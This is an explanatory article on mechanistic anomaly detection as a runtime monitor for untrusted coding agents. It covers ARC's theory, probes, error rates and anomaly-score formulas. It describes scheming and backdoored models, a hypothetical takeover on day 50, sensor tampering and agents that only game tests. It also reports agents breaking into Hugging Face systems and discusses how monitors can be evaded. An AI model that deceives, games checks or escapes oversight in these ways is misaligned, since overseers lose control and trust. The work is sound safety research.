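# Mechanistic anomaly detection as a runtime monitor for untrusted AI agents

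## The monitoring problem and its basic terms

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a family of techniques for flagging outputs that an AI model produces by an unusual internal process, even when the input and output look normal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, introduced the idea in a November 2022 post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has worked out internally but does not show in its output.

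*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists mechanistic anomaly detection among the ways to monitor an AI system in real time, because an action taken for abnormal reasons "may be a sign of suspicious behavior". Such a monitor would run alongside an AI agent and flag actions that someone should check.

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, a model that edits files, runs commands and submits changes to the company's code. The agent proposes 100,000 actions, ten of which are harmful. For example, one weakens the login system and another deletes records the company needs. Nobody knows in advance which ten are harmful, and the company's reviewer has time to examine only 1,000 actions, or 1%. If the reviewer picked them at random, there would be about a 90% chance of missing all ten. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why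 the problem is hard, because harmful actions are rare and reviewers can examine only a small share of all actions.

The coding agent is the *untrusted agent*, a capable model that takes actions in deployment and might misbehave on purpose. The *trusted reviewer* is a person, or a model that the company believes does not misbehave. The 1,000 examinations are the *review budget*. An *output monitor* sits between the agent and the reviewer. It is a weaker trusted model that rates how suspicious the agent's visible text and actions are. The company would like to use a stronger model for this job, but it does not trust its strongest model.

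### One action, from proposal to outcome

An engineer asks the agent to repair a failing payment test. The agent reads a dozen files and then proposes a four-line change to the script that deploys the payment service. Before the change takes effect, the output monitor reads the request, the agent's earlier steps and the four lines, and returns a suspicion score of 12 out of 100. A second monitor, with access to the agent's internals, computes an *anomaly score*, which measures how far the processing behind those four lines departs from the processing behind actions the company believes are normal.

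A rule compares the scores with a threshold, which the company has set so that about 1,000 of the 100,000 actions go to review. If this action exceeds the threshold, the system holds the change and sends it to the trusted reviewer, who approves or rejects it. Otherwise, the change takes effect without review. Sending an action to the reviewer is called *escalation*.

Escalating the four lines gives the reviewer a chance to stop them if they are harmful, but uses up one review and keeps the engineer waiting if they are harmless. The company could avoid the wait by escalating after the change has taken effect, but the reviewer would then have to repair any damage instead of preventing it. That is tolerable for a badly formatted file but not for a leaked password. The example also assumes that the reviewer recognises harm on seeing it. Real reviewers will sometimes miss it, so the number of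 harmful actions that a monitor escalates is an upper limit on the number that the company stops.

AI developers ran into this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported about 1,200 agents in unsanctioned contact, more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and about 700 participants in the attack. The three investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company paused internal access to another model after it took unwanted actions, then restored access with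 a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### Activations, probes and error rates

OpenAI's post gives no figures for how often its monitor catches a bad action or stops a good one. Anyone comparing monitors needs both rates. For monitors that work on a model's internals, they also need terms for what the monitors measure.

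A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A toy layer might produce two of them, 1.1 and 5.0. A layer in a large language model produces thousands for every word, or piece of a word, that it processes. Whoever runs the model can use a program to record the activations while the agent writes its four lines.

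A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether some concept is present. To build one, researchers label inputs by whether they show the concept, run the model on them and fit the classifier to the resulting activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. With weights of 2 and 0, the toy layer gives 2 × 1.1 + 0 × 5.0 = 2.2. If the fitted cut-off is 3, the probe predicts that the concept is absent. The second activation has a weight of 0 because it did not help to tell the two groups of labelled examples apart.

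Two rates describe the errors of any monitor that flags actions. Suppose the software company's monitor flags 1,000 actions, including seven of the ten harmful ones. Its *detection rate*, the share of harmful actions that it flags, is 70%. The other 993 flagged actions come from the 99,990 harmless ones, so its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions that it flags, is just under 1%. (Much of the literature calls these the true positive rate and the false positive rate.) Because harm is so rare here, even a 1% false-alarm rate fills almost the whole review budget.

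Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the monitor catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if two harmful actions score 9 and 4, and three harmless actions score 6, 3 and 1, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless action. The harmful action scores higher in every pair except 4 and 6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

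AUROC can mislead someone with a small review budget. Suppose one monitor ranks nine of the ten harmful actions at the very top of the list and the tenth at the very bottom, while another ranks about 10,000 harmless actions above all ten. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but a reviewer who reads the top 1,000 actions finds nine harmful ones with the first monitor and none with the second.

### Three ways to monitor the agent

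The output monitor works from what the agent writes and does. It needs no access to the agent's internals, and the reviewer can look at the same text that aroused suspicion. But the agent may be a better programmer than the monitor, which could then mistake a harmful change for a clumsy or clever one. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) begins its case for looking inside the network with another limitation, that people can often verify that a network's output is right but cannot reliably tell whether normal or anomalous mechanisms produced it. The four lines, for instance, might repair the test and also do something else.

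The company could instead train a probe on labelled misbehaviour. It would collect past cases of sabotage, or stage some, and fit the probe to distinguish the activations behind them from those behind honest work. This gives the monitor a definite target but ties it to the examples. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can identify only concepts its makers were already looking for and had defined well enough to build good data. They add that probes pick up correlations, so one trained on deception might respond when a model merely recognises deception in something it reads. At the software company, that could mean an alarm each time the agent worked through a report about somebody else's security flaw. They still think a method that flags both deceiving and recognising deception could be useful, since it would catch the dangerous case too.

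An anomaly detector starts from the opposite kind of data. In a podcast interview (Filan, 2023), ARC researcher Mark Xu explained the principle with the example of a widget factory. The people who run the factory don't know what a bad widget is like, but they know that the average widget is good. So they measure every widget and hold back any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. (The standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers usually spreads.) MAD applies the same idea to a model's reasoning instead of its outputs.

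The coding agent's counterpart to the ordinary widgets is a *trusted set* of examples on which the company believes the agent behaved normally and for normal reasons. Suppose the first activation of the toy layer averages 1.0 across the trusted set, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the second averages 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new action's activations are 1.1 and 5.0. The first is ordinary, but the second is four standard deviations above average, so the anomaly detector flags the action. The probe described above ignored the second activation and let the action pass.

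Practical detectors are more elaborate but use the same kind of data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. If the two models later diverge, the suspect model is probably running a computation that the reference model had no chance to learn. The training uses no labels or information about what triggers the hidden behaviour.

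Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) offer one comparison between a detector of this sort and a probe in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one group of names, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They trained their detectors only on easy questions with the first group of names. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, a detector that measured distance from the average activations reached a mean AUROC of 0.816 at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, compared with 0.642 for a probe trained on labelled misconceptions and correct statements.

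The comparison illustrates how a probe performs worse when its labels do not match the behaviour it is meant to detect. The labels here described broad misconceptions, whereas the models had learned particular faulty rules. A probe with labelled examples of those rules would be much harder to beat, so the result does not show that probes are worse in general. But a company guarding against an unfamiliar kind of sabotage has little chance of obtaining labels that match it.

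### The hope and the doubt

Anomaly detectors are attractive because they need no examples of the misbehaviour. Johnston and colleagues distinguish a low-stakes setting, in which developers collect bad cases as they arise and improve the detector over time, from a harder one, in which the detector has to catch the behaviour the first time it appears. A probe trained on past misbehaviour suits the low-stakes setting. A company is in the harder setting if one harmful action can do lasting damage, and there an anomaly detector at least has the data it needs. Xu told Filan that the detector would only have to establish that a model has stopped doing the kind of thing it did in training, not that it is being deceptive. He was unsure whether this would be easier.

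Anomaly detection can flag harmless behavior, because unusual does not mean harmful. Xu himself gives the example of a model whose training data all date from before 2024. When it first encounters a 2024 date in deployment, something that had always been constant has changed, and a strict detector raises an alarm. A coding agent would constantly produce such cases, such as when it uses a new software library or serves a customer in a new country. Xu hopes that a good account of mechanisms would let most of them pass. A model that has learned to add, for instance, still adds in the same way when given larger numbers than it has ever seen. Whether an anomaly score can distinguish an unfamiliar input from an abnormal mechanism depends on what it means to act for an abnormal reason. The toy score above cannot, because it uses only averages and spreads.

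More trusted data would help, up to a point. Xu argues that with a million clean samples the false-alarm rate should be around one in a million, provided the agent keeps meeting the same distribution of cases, because any harmless behaviour more common than that would already have appeared. This is persuasive for any single kind of behaviour, but programming work probably contains a great many rare kinds, and together they can be common. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next case will be of a new kind is the share of past cases whose kind has occurred exactly once. If 2,000 of 100,000 trusted actions were the only ones of their kind, about 2% of later actions would be of a new kind. A detector that flagged them all would raise about 2,000 alarms per 100,000 actions, twice what the reviewer can handle, and nearly all of them would concern honest work.

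Xu assumes that the trusted set contains no harmful actions, but acknowledges that people may dispute this. If a harmful action were included unrecognised, the detector would treat the process behind it as normal and might not flag the next similar action.

The detector could still be useful, because at the software company a flag leads to a review rather than a shutdown. Most flagged actions can be harmless as long as reviewers find harmful ones often enough to justify their time. But the output monitor's flags need review too. Suppose the output monitor alone would catch six of the ten harmful actions if it used all 1,000 reviews. If the company gives 200 of those reviews to the anomaly detector, the detector has to find more harmful actions with them than the output monitor would have. The company also has to pay for recording activations, the extra computation and a trusted set it has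 reason to rely on. What must an anomaly score detect, and at what cost, to improve on an output monitor?

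## What it means to act for an abnormal reason

ARC's 2022 proposal starts with a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will see over the next hour. The diamond's owner wants to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays where it is from those in which it only appears to stay because someone tampers with the cameras or leaves a fake. Both look the same on screen. ARC suggests collecting situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there, working out why the model predicts a diamond in them, and then checking whether the same explanation holds for each new prediction of a diamond.

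ARC wants an explanation of how these particular weights, run on these inputs, produce this pattern of pixels. Saying that the model predicts a diamond because training pushed it to match reality is not enough, since that is equally true when it predicts a convincing fake. Suppose the model simulates the room in detail. Its pictures of the diamond hold steady because simulated light keeps reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that does not change. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the pictures hold steady only because the robber noted how the diamond looked and built something that reflects light in the same way. The old explanation then fails, and it would fail even for a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom, because the original atoms did not stay in place undisturbed. ARC thinks it may be impossible to steal the diamond and still have it appear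 on camera for the normal reason.

At the software company, the payment test has the same role as the camera. The agent's four-line change makes the failing test pass. Normally a test passes because the agent found and fixed the fault, but it could also pass because the agent worked out what the test checks and satisfied only that.

### The definition

ARC states the problem using a function f that maps each input to a number. The function combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a dataset D, the values of f vary around their mean, E[f]. Given a new input x∗, ARC asks how much of the deviation f(x∗) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from something new.

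Suppose f is the agent's estimate of the chance that a change will pass the company's tests. Across D, the estimates average 0.70 and are higher for changes that repair the fault better. For the four lines, the estimate is 0.95, a deviation of 0.25. If the quality of the repair accounts for 0.23 of that, the action is normal. If it accounts for only 0.05, the other 0.20 has a different source and the detector should flag the action. Dividing the deviation this way is hard because it requires an explanation that traces the estimate back through the network to its causes, and ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of what such an explanation is.

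Conventional anomaly detection flags x∗ if it looks unlike the examples in D. Under ARC's definition, x∗ is anomalous if the model handles it differently, and either can happen without the other. Filan raised the case of an AI journalist that comes across a coup unlike anything in its training. Xu hoped that a detector would not flag the journalist if it still described what its cameras showed, because it would then have processed an odd input in the normal way. ARC gives an example of an ordinary input that can be processed abnormally. A language model has written in a story that one event occurred at 12:03, and now writes that another occurred at 12:04. The usual reason is that the model has inferred that the events were a minute apart. It might instead have inferred that someone scheduled the second event almost exactly 24 hours after the first, and the sentence would read the same.

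### Deceptive models and backdoors

ARC hopes this helps with deception mainly because of an argument about what makes a model's answers vary. ARC imagines a model trained to predict videos but whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. In deployment it gives deliberately wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but in training the answers vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to report them honestly stays fixed, whereas in deployment the answers vary with its strategy.

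Filan tested this idea with a hypothetical model that checks the date before every decision, plans to take over on day 50, and is trained only on the first 40 days. Xu answered that any explanation of the model's good behaviour would have to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 it comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector can flag the action without knowing what the model does next.

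This would let a monitor catch an untrusted agent's first harmful action. ARC expected developers to respond to a flag by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. It conceded that this might not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or nobody could judge the case properly. Escalation reduces the risk from a shutdown, since the company holds back one action and leaves the agent running, but it doesn't help a reviewer who cannot tell whether the action is harmful.

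ARC proposed backdoors as a test case. Researchers train a model to do a task on a clean dataset, and also train it to output large numbers on a second dataset whose inputs contain a trigger. The model then has two clearly different mechanisms, and the researchers know which one produced each output. The detector has to recognise the inputs on which the output is large because of the backdoor. Researchers can set this up even in very small models, and can make the test difficult by having the defender commit to a detection method before an attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor.

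The detector has a large advantage in this test because it sees the input containing the trigger. ARC expected this to make detection "radically easier" than finding out whether a model has a backdoor without seeing an attack. A runtime monitor has the same advantage because it processes each action as the agent proposes it.

ARC thought that any sound method should detect backdoors, but it called them much more artificial than the distinctions it ultimately cares about. Researchers install a backdoor as a separate response to a trigger, whereas an agent that turns against its users might do so with the same planning ability it uses for ordinary tasks. ARC therefore also suggested tests in which both the normal and abnormal mechanisms arise naturally. One uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In the training examples, whenever a second sensor fires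 exactly 200 steps after a first, a single "glider", a small moving pattern, has crossed both. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

### The modest and the ambitious version

How much a detector must achieve depends on how much the trusted set covers. In the modest version, the trusted set is so broad that the detector can flag everything outside it. Xu described this to Filan as a whitelist. Developers list the mechanisms that occurred in training and flag all others. People then inspect each flagged case and add its mechanism to the list if they find it harmless. This works if people have time to inspect the cases, can recognise harm when they see it, and do not need the AI to keep acting in ways they don't understand.

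In the ambitious version, the trusted set contains only easy cases that people can check, and the detector has to generalise to hard cases that they can't. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth, and the AI might do something unprecedented to deflect it or use the distraction to start a rebellion. Both actions would be new, but the detector has to flag only the rebellion. ARC found the same difficulty in its vault example. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, it was safe only because nobody touched it. When the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector may fail to distinguish the defence from camera tampering.

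The modest version suits a company that has a reviewer. ARC said that when the concern is deception, it may be acceptable to flag unfamiliar situations and apply oversight to them. But ARC's rule for deciding what to flag shows that even this version can produce many false alarms.

The rule assumes that a behaviour on the trusted set has several separate reasons, each responsible for a known share of cases. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they have prepared the set carefully and believe that the bad ones together account for at most a small share, ε. Any group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases could therefore be the full list of good ones. For each new action, the detector finds which of these groups explains the action least well, and flags the action if that group fails to explain it.

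Suppose ε is 2% and there are three reasons, with shares of 60%, 39% and 1%. The detector can leave out the 1% reason, because the other two cover 99%, so it flags any action that depends on that reason alone. It cannot leave out the 60% or the 39% reason, so actions that depend on either one pass. Now suppose there are 100 reasons, each with a 1% share. The detector can leave out any one of them, so it flags every action that depends on a single reason, although all 100 are familiar. ARC considered these false alarms mild and manageable. Developers could make ε small enough by preparing a cleaner trusted set, or ask the AI for plans that follow the normal mix of reasons. Software work probably resembles the 100 small reasons more than the three large ones, so the company would need a very clean trusted set or many reviews.

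For the ambitious version, ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Xu told Filan that the aim is for the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, while allowing it to be in the vault for any reason. Suppose the diamond is present in half of all training cases, and each sensor reports it in half of all training cases. Both sensors report it together in 50% of cases, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because the same diamond sets off both.

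On a new input, the detector looks for a set of mechanisms that explains each sensor's reading but not their agreement. Such a set exists if the AI has tampered with both sensors, because one trick explains the camera's reading, another explains the plate's, and simultaneous faults were so rare in training that the detector can ignore that combination. If the AI has defended the diamond, there is no such set. The defence kept the diamond safe, and the detector cannot drop the link from a safe diamond to both sensors, because that link explains nearly all the agreement in training.

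Filan objected that the AI's goal of faking both readings is also a common cause. Xu replied that an explanation would have to describe how the AI manipulated each sensor, but admitted that this part was confusing. ARC had already set the idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, explained his doubts in a 2025 series of posts that ARC announced on its blog. He first argues that a detector will flag harmless novelty. In his example, the trusted set contains no nanobots. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi doubts that any definition would say the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason and still count camera tampering as an anomaly.

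According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms, but expected them only when something outlandish happened. He expected them whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He was not sure this was a real disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. But how often false alarms happen matters a great deal to the software company, because a coding agent constantly encounters situations that differ from earlier ones in similarly small ways.

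ARC had acknowledged the problem in its original post. It suggested the second sensor and reviewing unfamiliar cases, and it also argued that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable. Such an AI could protect the diamond in ways that no human understood, as long as the diamond still appeared on camera for the usual reason.

Matolcsi's next objection concerns *schemers*, models that behave well only because this serves a hidden goal. A schemer always does whatever will help it gain power in the long run, which explains both its good behavior in training and its eventual betrayal of its users. The betrayal therefore counts as normal if "the usual reason" is defined broadly, but a narrow definition brings back the false alarms. Matolcsi allows that a good definition may exist between the two, but he never understood why ARC believed there had to be one.

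Filan had raised a similar point with Xu, who called it "an extremely valid objection". Xu's answer about day 50 works well when the betrayal depends on a check that always gave the same result in training. It is less clear what would change in a model that constantly estimates its chances of success and acts once that estimate has gradually risen high enough.

Paul Christiano offers another answer in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). He imagines using an explanation of the model to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The estimate would not explicitly identify a takeover attempt, but it would rise sharply when one began. This avoids the dispute about whether the schemer's reason is new, because the estimate depends on the action's consequences. Christiano notes an exception for a takeover that people would not notice even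 if they investigated. To handle that case, he says, researchers would eventually have to refer to the causes of what they observe, which is the problem the diamond was meant to illustrate.

The remaining objection is that a deceptive model may have committed small, invisible acts of subversion throughout training, so a later betrayal would not be entirely new. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to build a training set that is diverse enough to be useful without including any such acts.

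ARC's ε allows for some bad reasons in the trusted set. The more misbehaviour the developers suspect, the larger they must make ε, but a larger ε also lets the detector leave out more honest reasons. If they raised ε to 40% in the example with three reasons, the detector would also flag actions that depended on the 39% reason. Xu told Filan that he did not quite know how to establish that a trusted set is clean. One idea was to compare the trained model with a randomly initialised one, which is too incoherent to hack any sensors, and check whether the diamond appears for the same reason with both. That would not help with a coding agent, because a randomly initialised model produces no working code to compare.

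### A slow trusted model and fragile tampering

Some of these objections arise because nobody has defined an anomaly precisely. Matolcsi reports that ARC often assumed a simpler setting to avoid this problem. In that setting, a trusted model T solves tasks slowly, through long chains of thought, and an untrusted model U solves the same tasks much faster. An anomaly is any case in which U acts differently from how T would, and the detector has to find it in about the time U takes, without running T. At the software company, T would be like a trusted reviewer with enough time to examine all 100,000 actions.

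This could be possible in principle, because U has learned to solve the same problems and may contain the information needed to predict T's answer. But Matolcsi does not see how T would help anyone find that information. ARC's rough idea was to match parts of U with parts of T that play the same role. Suppose, however, that T plays chess by searching through every possible continuation, while U is a fast neural network. The two often choose the same move, but Matolcsi cannot imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the exhaustive search. He therefore doubts that this approach would reveal when U plays badly on purpose. If T can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why the models agree would have to cover those searches and consultations too. He concludes that a trusted model makes the question clearer but not much easier to answer.

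Christiano also gives a chess example that does not rely on a slow trusted model. If researchers could explain how a chess program works, they could estimate its chance of winning a given game, and the estimate would be lower whenever the program was not trying. He expects such an explanation to be about as hard to find as one for a large language model.

Matolcsi also describes a later idea at ARC, that tampering can be distinguished from harmless novelty by its fragility. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan to protect the diamond may let the robber succeed, but all the cameras will then show an empty vault. If the plan was to fake the cameras, deleting half its steps may leave one camera showing the diamond while another shows that it has gone. A detector could therefore predict the results of many partial plans and treat any contradiction as a sign of tampering.

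Matolcsi considers this clever and possibly useful, but he has several doubts:

- ARC had not worked out how to do it, or why explanations of the model would be a good tool for it. If the plan were in English, anyone could delete half of the sentences.
- The number of partial plans grows exponentially. A plan with 30 steps has more than a billion. Matolcsi worries less about this, because an efficient search might be enough.
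- The AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras. Half of that plan may simply fail, without producing a contradiction. ARC's apparent answer was to delete parts of the explanation instead, such as the fact that the people will tamper with the first camera. Matolcsi does not know what would happen if one deleted "gravity is constant" from the explanation of an honest plan.
- The robber may be attacking the cameras as well. An honest AI would defend all of them, but half of its plan would leave some exposed and produce a contradiction, so the detector would flag it. Matolcsi says that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

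### Where ARC's work stands in 2026

There may also be mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes the test if, for a randomly chosen smaller number a, dividing aⁿ by n leaves a remainder of a. Primes always pass, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

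A prime passes the Fermat test because it has no smaller prime factors, while the composite number 561 passes by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 (each of its prime factors minus one) all divide 560. Mathematicians did not know of better tests until the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. Someone who had only the Fermat test might be unable to tell the two mechanisms apart.

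ARC's post gives a rough 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It reports no known definite counterexample and suggests that practical methods could work for a long time even if one exists. If no efficient test could identify tampering, interpretability research would face the same barrier as anomaly detection.

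ARC's more immediate difficulty is finding explanations at all. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides ARC's plan into defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a behaviour occurred in a particular case because of a given explanation. ARC thought the second step was the most likely to be the main technical risk.

ARC still puts estimation before MAD. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by Michael Winer that ARC had published by May 2026, describes a plan to estimate from a model's internals how often it would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate. Winer lists MAD last of five ingredients, labels it optional, and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind MAD into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or provided serious evidence for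 it. He says he cannot explain how it would work and does not think anyone else at ARC can either. He speaks only for himself, and says many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

In the more recent *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still believes that explanations would help developers train models according to the causes of what they observe. ARC has spent little time on this use recently because finding explanations will probably be the bottleneck. In the comments, he says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In 2023, Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome of the work on MAD was "nothing".

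### Consequences for statistical detectors

The detectors that researchers have built do not depend on ARC's research succeeding. Those of Johnston and colleagues, for example, work without an explanation of how the model produced its answer. In 2022, ARC welcomed practical approaches of this kind, even if they would not work for every future model. ARC's failure to find a precise conjecture is not evidence that these detectors fail on current models.

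Nothing in ARC's theory supports statistical detectors. A statistical detector measures how unusual the activations are, so it catches an abnormal reason only if that reason makes the activations unusual. Tests can show that this happens with particular backdoors or faulty rules, but there is no argument that it also happens when an agent has its own reasons for misbehaving.

Matolcsi's objections apply to these detectors to different degrees. Harmless novelty is probably a greater problem for them than for ARC's ideal detector, since a new programming library can change the activations even if the agent reasons about it in the usual way. Misbehaviour in the trusted set is just as serious a problem for them. The argument about schemers is weaker here, because a statistical detector only needs the agent's activations to change when the agent recognises its opportunity to betray. It does not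 have to decide whether the betrayal happens for the same ultimate reason as earlier good behaviour. Experiments are needed to test whether the activations do change.

Researchers can use ARC's definition to design those experiments. If every harmful test case also contains an unfamiliar trigger, a high score might reflect the trigger rather than the mechanism. Researchers should therefore include honest actions on unfamiliar inputs and harmful actions on inputs that look routine. A detector that flags the honest actions as often as the harmful ones is mainly measuring novelty, which the company might be able to measure from the text alone.

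## Computing an anomaly score from a model's internals

To compute an anomaly score, the software company first collects a trusted set of examples and records the agent's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as it works through them. The company then fits a statistical description of normal processing to these activations and measures how far the activations for each new action depart from it. The agent produces separate activations at every layer and for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the company also has to combine many measurements into one score per action.

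### Building the trusted set

Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes a model's behaviour on the trusted set as normal "by assumption", and no later step in the calculation checks this.

The assumption applies to the agent's reasons as well as its results, and Keenan and colleagues concede that examples whose mechanisms can be trusted may be hard to obtain. The company's ordinary records are not enough. Suppose it uses 5,000 past changes that passed their tests and satisfied a reviewer as its trusted examples. In 200 of them, the agent aimed only to pass the tests, which happened to check everything that mattered. All 5,000 changes are good, but the detector will treat aiming only to pass the tests as normal.

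Researchers can avoid this problem because they train the abnormal behaviour into the model themselves. Johnston and colleagues knew which prompts called for correct answers and which for a faulty rule, so they could fill the trusted set with the first kind. The company doesn't have this knowledge. It could choose small tasks in which a reviewer can follow every step, but these would be mostly easy, and the agent also does hard work.

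Johnston and colleagues tested a gap of this kind by taking trusted questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and test questions from the hardest quarter. EleutherAI, the research group behind that work, had earlier plotted the activations for questions about whether a city's population exceeds a given number. Halfway through the network, the direction in which the activations varied most separated normal cases from anomalous ones. The direction with the next most variation separated the easy trusted questions from hard questions that the model also answered normally. EleutherAI thought the second direction might track population size, which it had used to rank the questions by difficulty. A harmless change in difficulty had therefore also shifted the activations, and a detector has to flag the anomalous cases without flagging that shift.

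One dataset of science questions had a more extreme, unintended gap. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions has almost no examples of an honest "false", so it may react to the answer instead of the reason for it. Similarly, if the software company's trusted set contained only web-page edits, the detector might react to any database change, whatever the agent's reason for making it. The trusted set should include every kind of work the agent does, with enough examples of the rare kinds to show how much they normally vary.

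A company using a detector also has to look for accidental features that all its trusted examples share. In the original version of the test, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could do well just by reacting to the absence of "Alice". Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with two groups of 16, and used different names in the trusted and test sets. A company that took all its trusted actions from one team's code could make the same mistake without noticing.

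Some trusted examples should be held back from the fitting so that their scores can show how much honest actions vary. A statistical description matches the examples it was fitted to better than it matches new ones, so scores on those examples would make normal behaviour look more uniform than it is.

The company has to rebuild the trusted set when it changes the model. An activation has meaning only within a particular set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the same position in another model may represent something else. Running old transcripts through the new model would produce new activations, but they would come from processing the old model's work, so the new model has to do the tasks itself. The company then needs new grounds for trusting the new model's reasons, because it could make the same four-line change for different ones.

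The trusted set also needs new examples when the agent's work changes, even if the weights stay the same. If the company starts using another programming language or gives the agent much longer tasks, the old set no longer covers what the agent normally does.

### Distance from the average

The most direct approach is to record the activations at one layer and calculate two things from the trusted set. The mean, μ, is the list of average activations. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new case x is

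D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The expression x − μ is the list of differences from the average, and the superscript ᵀ turns it from a column into a row so the multiplication gives a single number. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, makes a difference count for less in directions where the trusted examples vary a lot. With a single activation, the distance is the number of standard deviations between that activation and its average.

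Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. One new case has activations (2, 2) and another has (2, −2). Both are 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. For two activations a and b with these variances and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

For (2, 2), this gives 0.8/0.19, or 4.21, so the distance is 2.05. For (2, −2), it gives 15.2/0.19, or 80, so the distance is 8.94. In both cases, each activation is two standard deviations from its mean, which is unremarkable alone, and a detector that examined each activation separately would give the two cases the same score. The second case has the larger distance because one activation rose while the other fell.

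This sensitivity to broken patterns is the main reason to expect the distance to carry information about mechanisms. If two parts of the agent are normally active together when it repairs a fault, an action in which only one is active may come from a different process. An unfamiliar but honest task could also activate only one of them.

Σ is hard to estimate for layers of realistic size. A layer with 4,096 activations, a common size, has about 8.4 million separate variances and covariances. If there are fewer trusted examples than activations, the examples do not vary at all in some directions, and the estimated Σ has no inverse. Keenan and colleagues used shrinkage for the Mahalanobis detectors they compared with their own method. Shrinkage blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one so that every direction has some variance.

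EleutherAI also tried measuring distance only along the top principal components, the directions in which the trusted examples vary most. This needs far fewer estimates but can discard the evidence of an anomaly. In the example above, the top component is the direction in which both activations rise together. The case (2, −2) is perpendicular to that direction, so its score would fall from 8.94 to zero.

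### Distance from the nearest trusted cases

The Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted set as one cloud around its average, but a coding agent's work probably forms several. Suppose an activation takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in four trusted text edits, and 10, 12, 14 and 16 in four trusted database changes. The average is about 6.6, so a new action with that value would have a Mahalanobis distance of almost zero, even though the nearest trusted action is 3.4 away.

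The *local outlier factor* compares a new case with its nearest neighbours in the trusted set. Let k be the number of neighbours. For a case a and a neighbour b, the reach r(a, b) is the distance between them, or the distance from b to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger. The local density of a is 1 divided by its average reach to its k nearest neighbours. Then

LOF(a) = (average local density of a's k nearest neighbours) / (local density of a)

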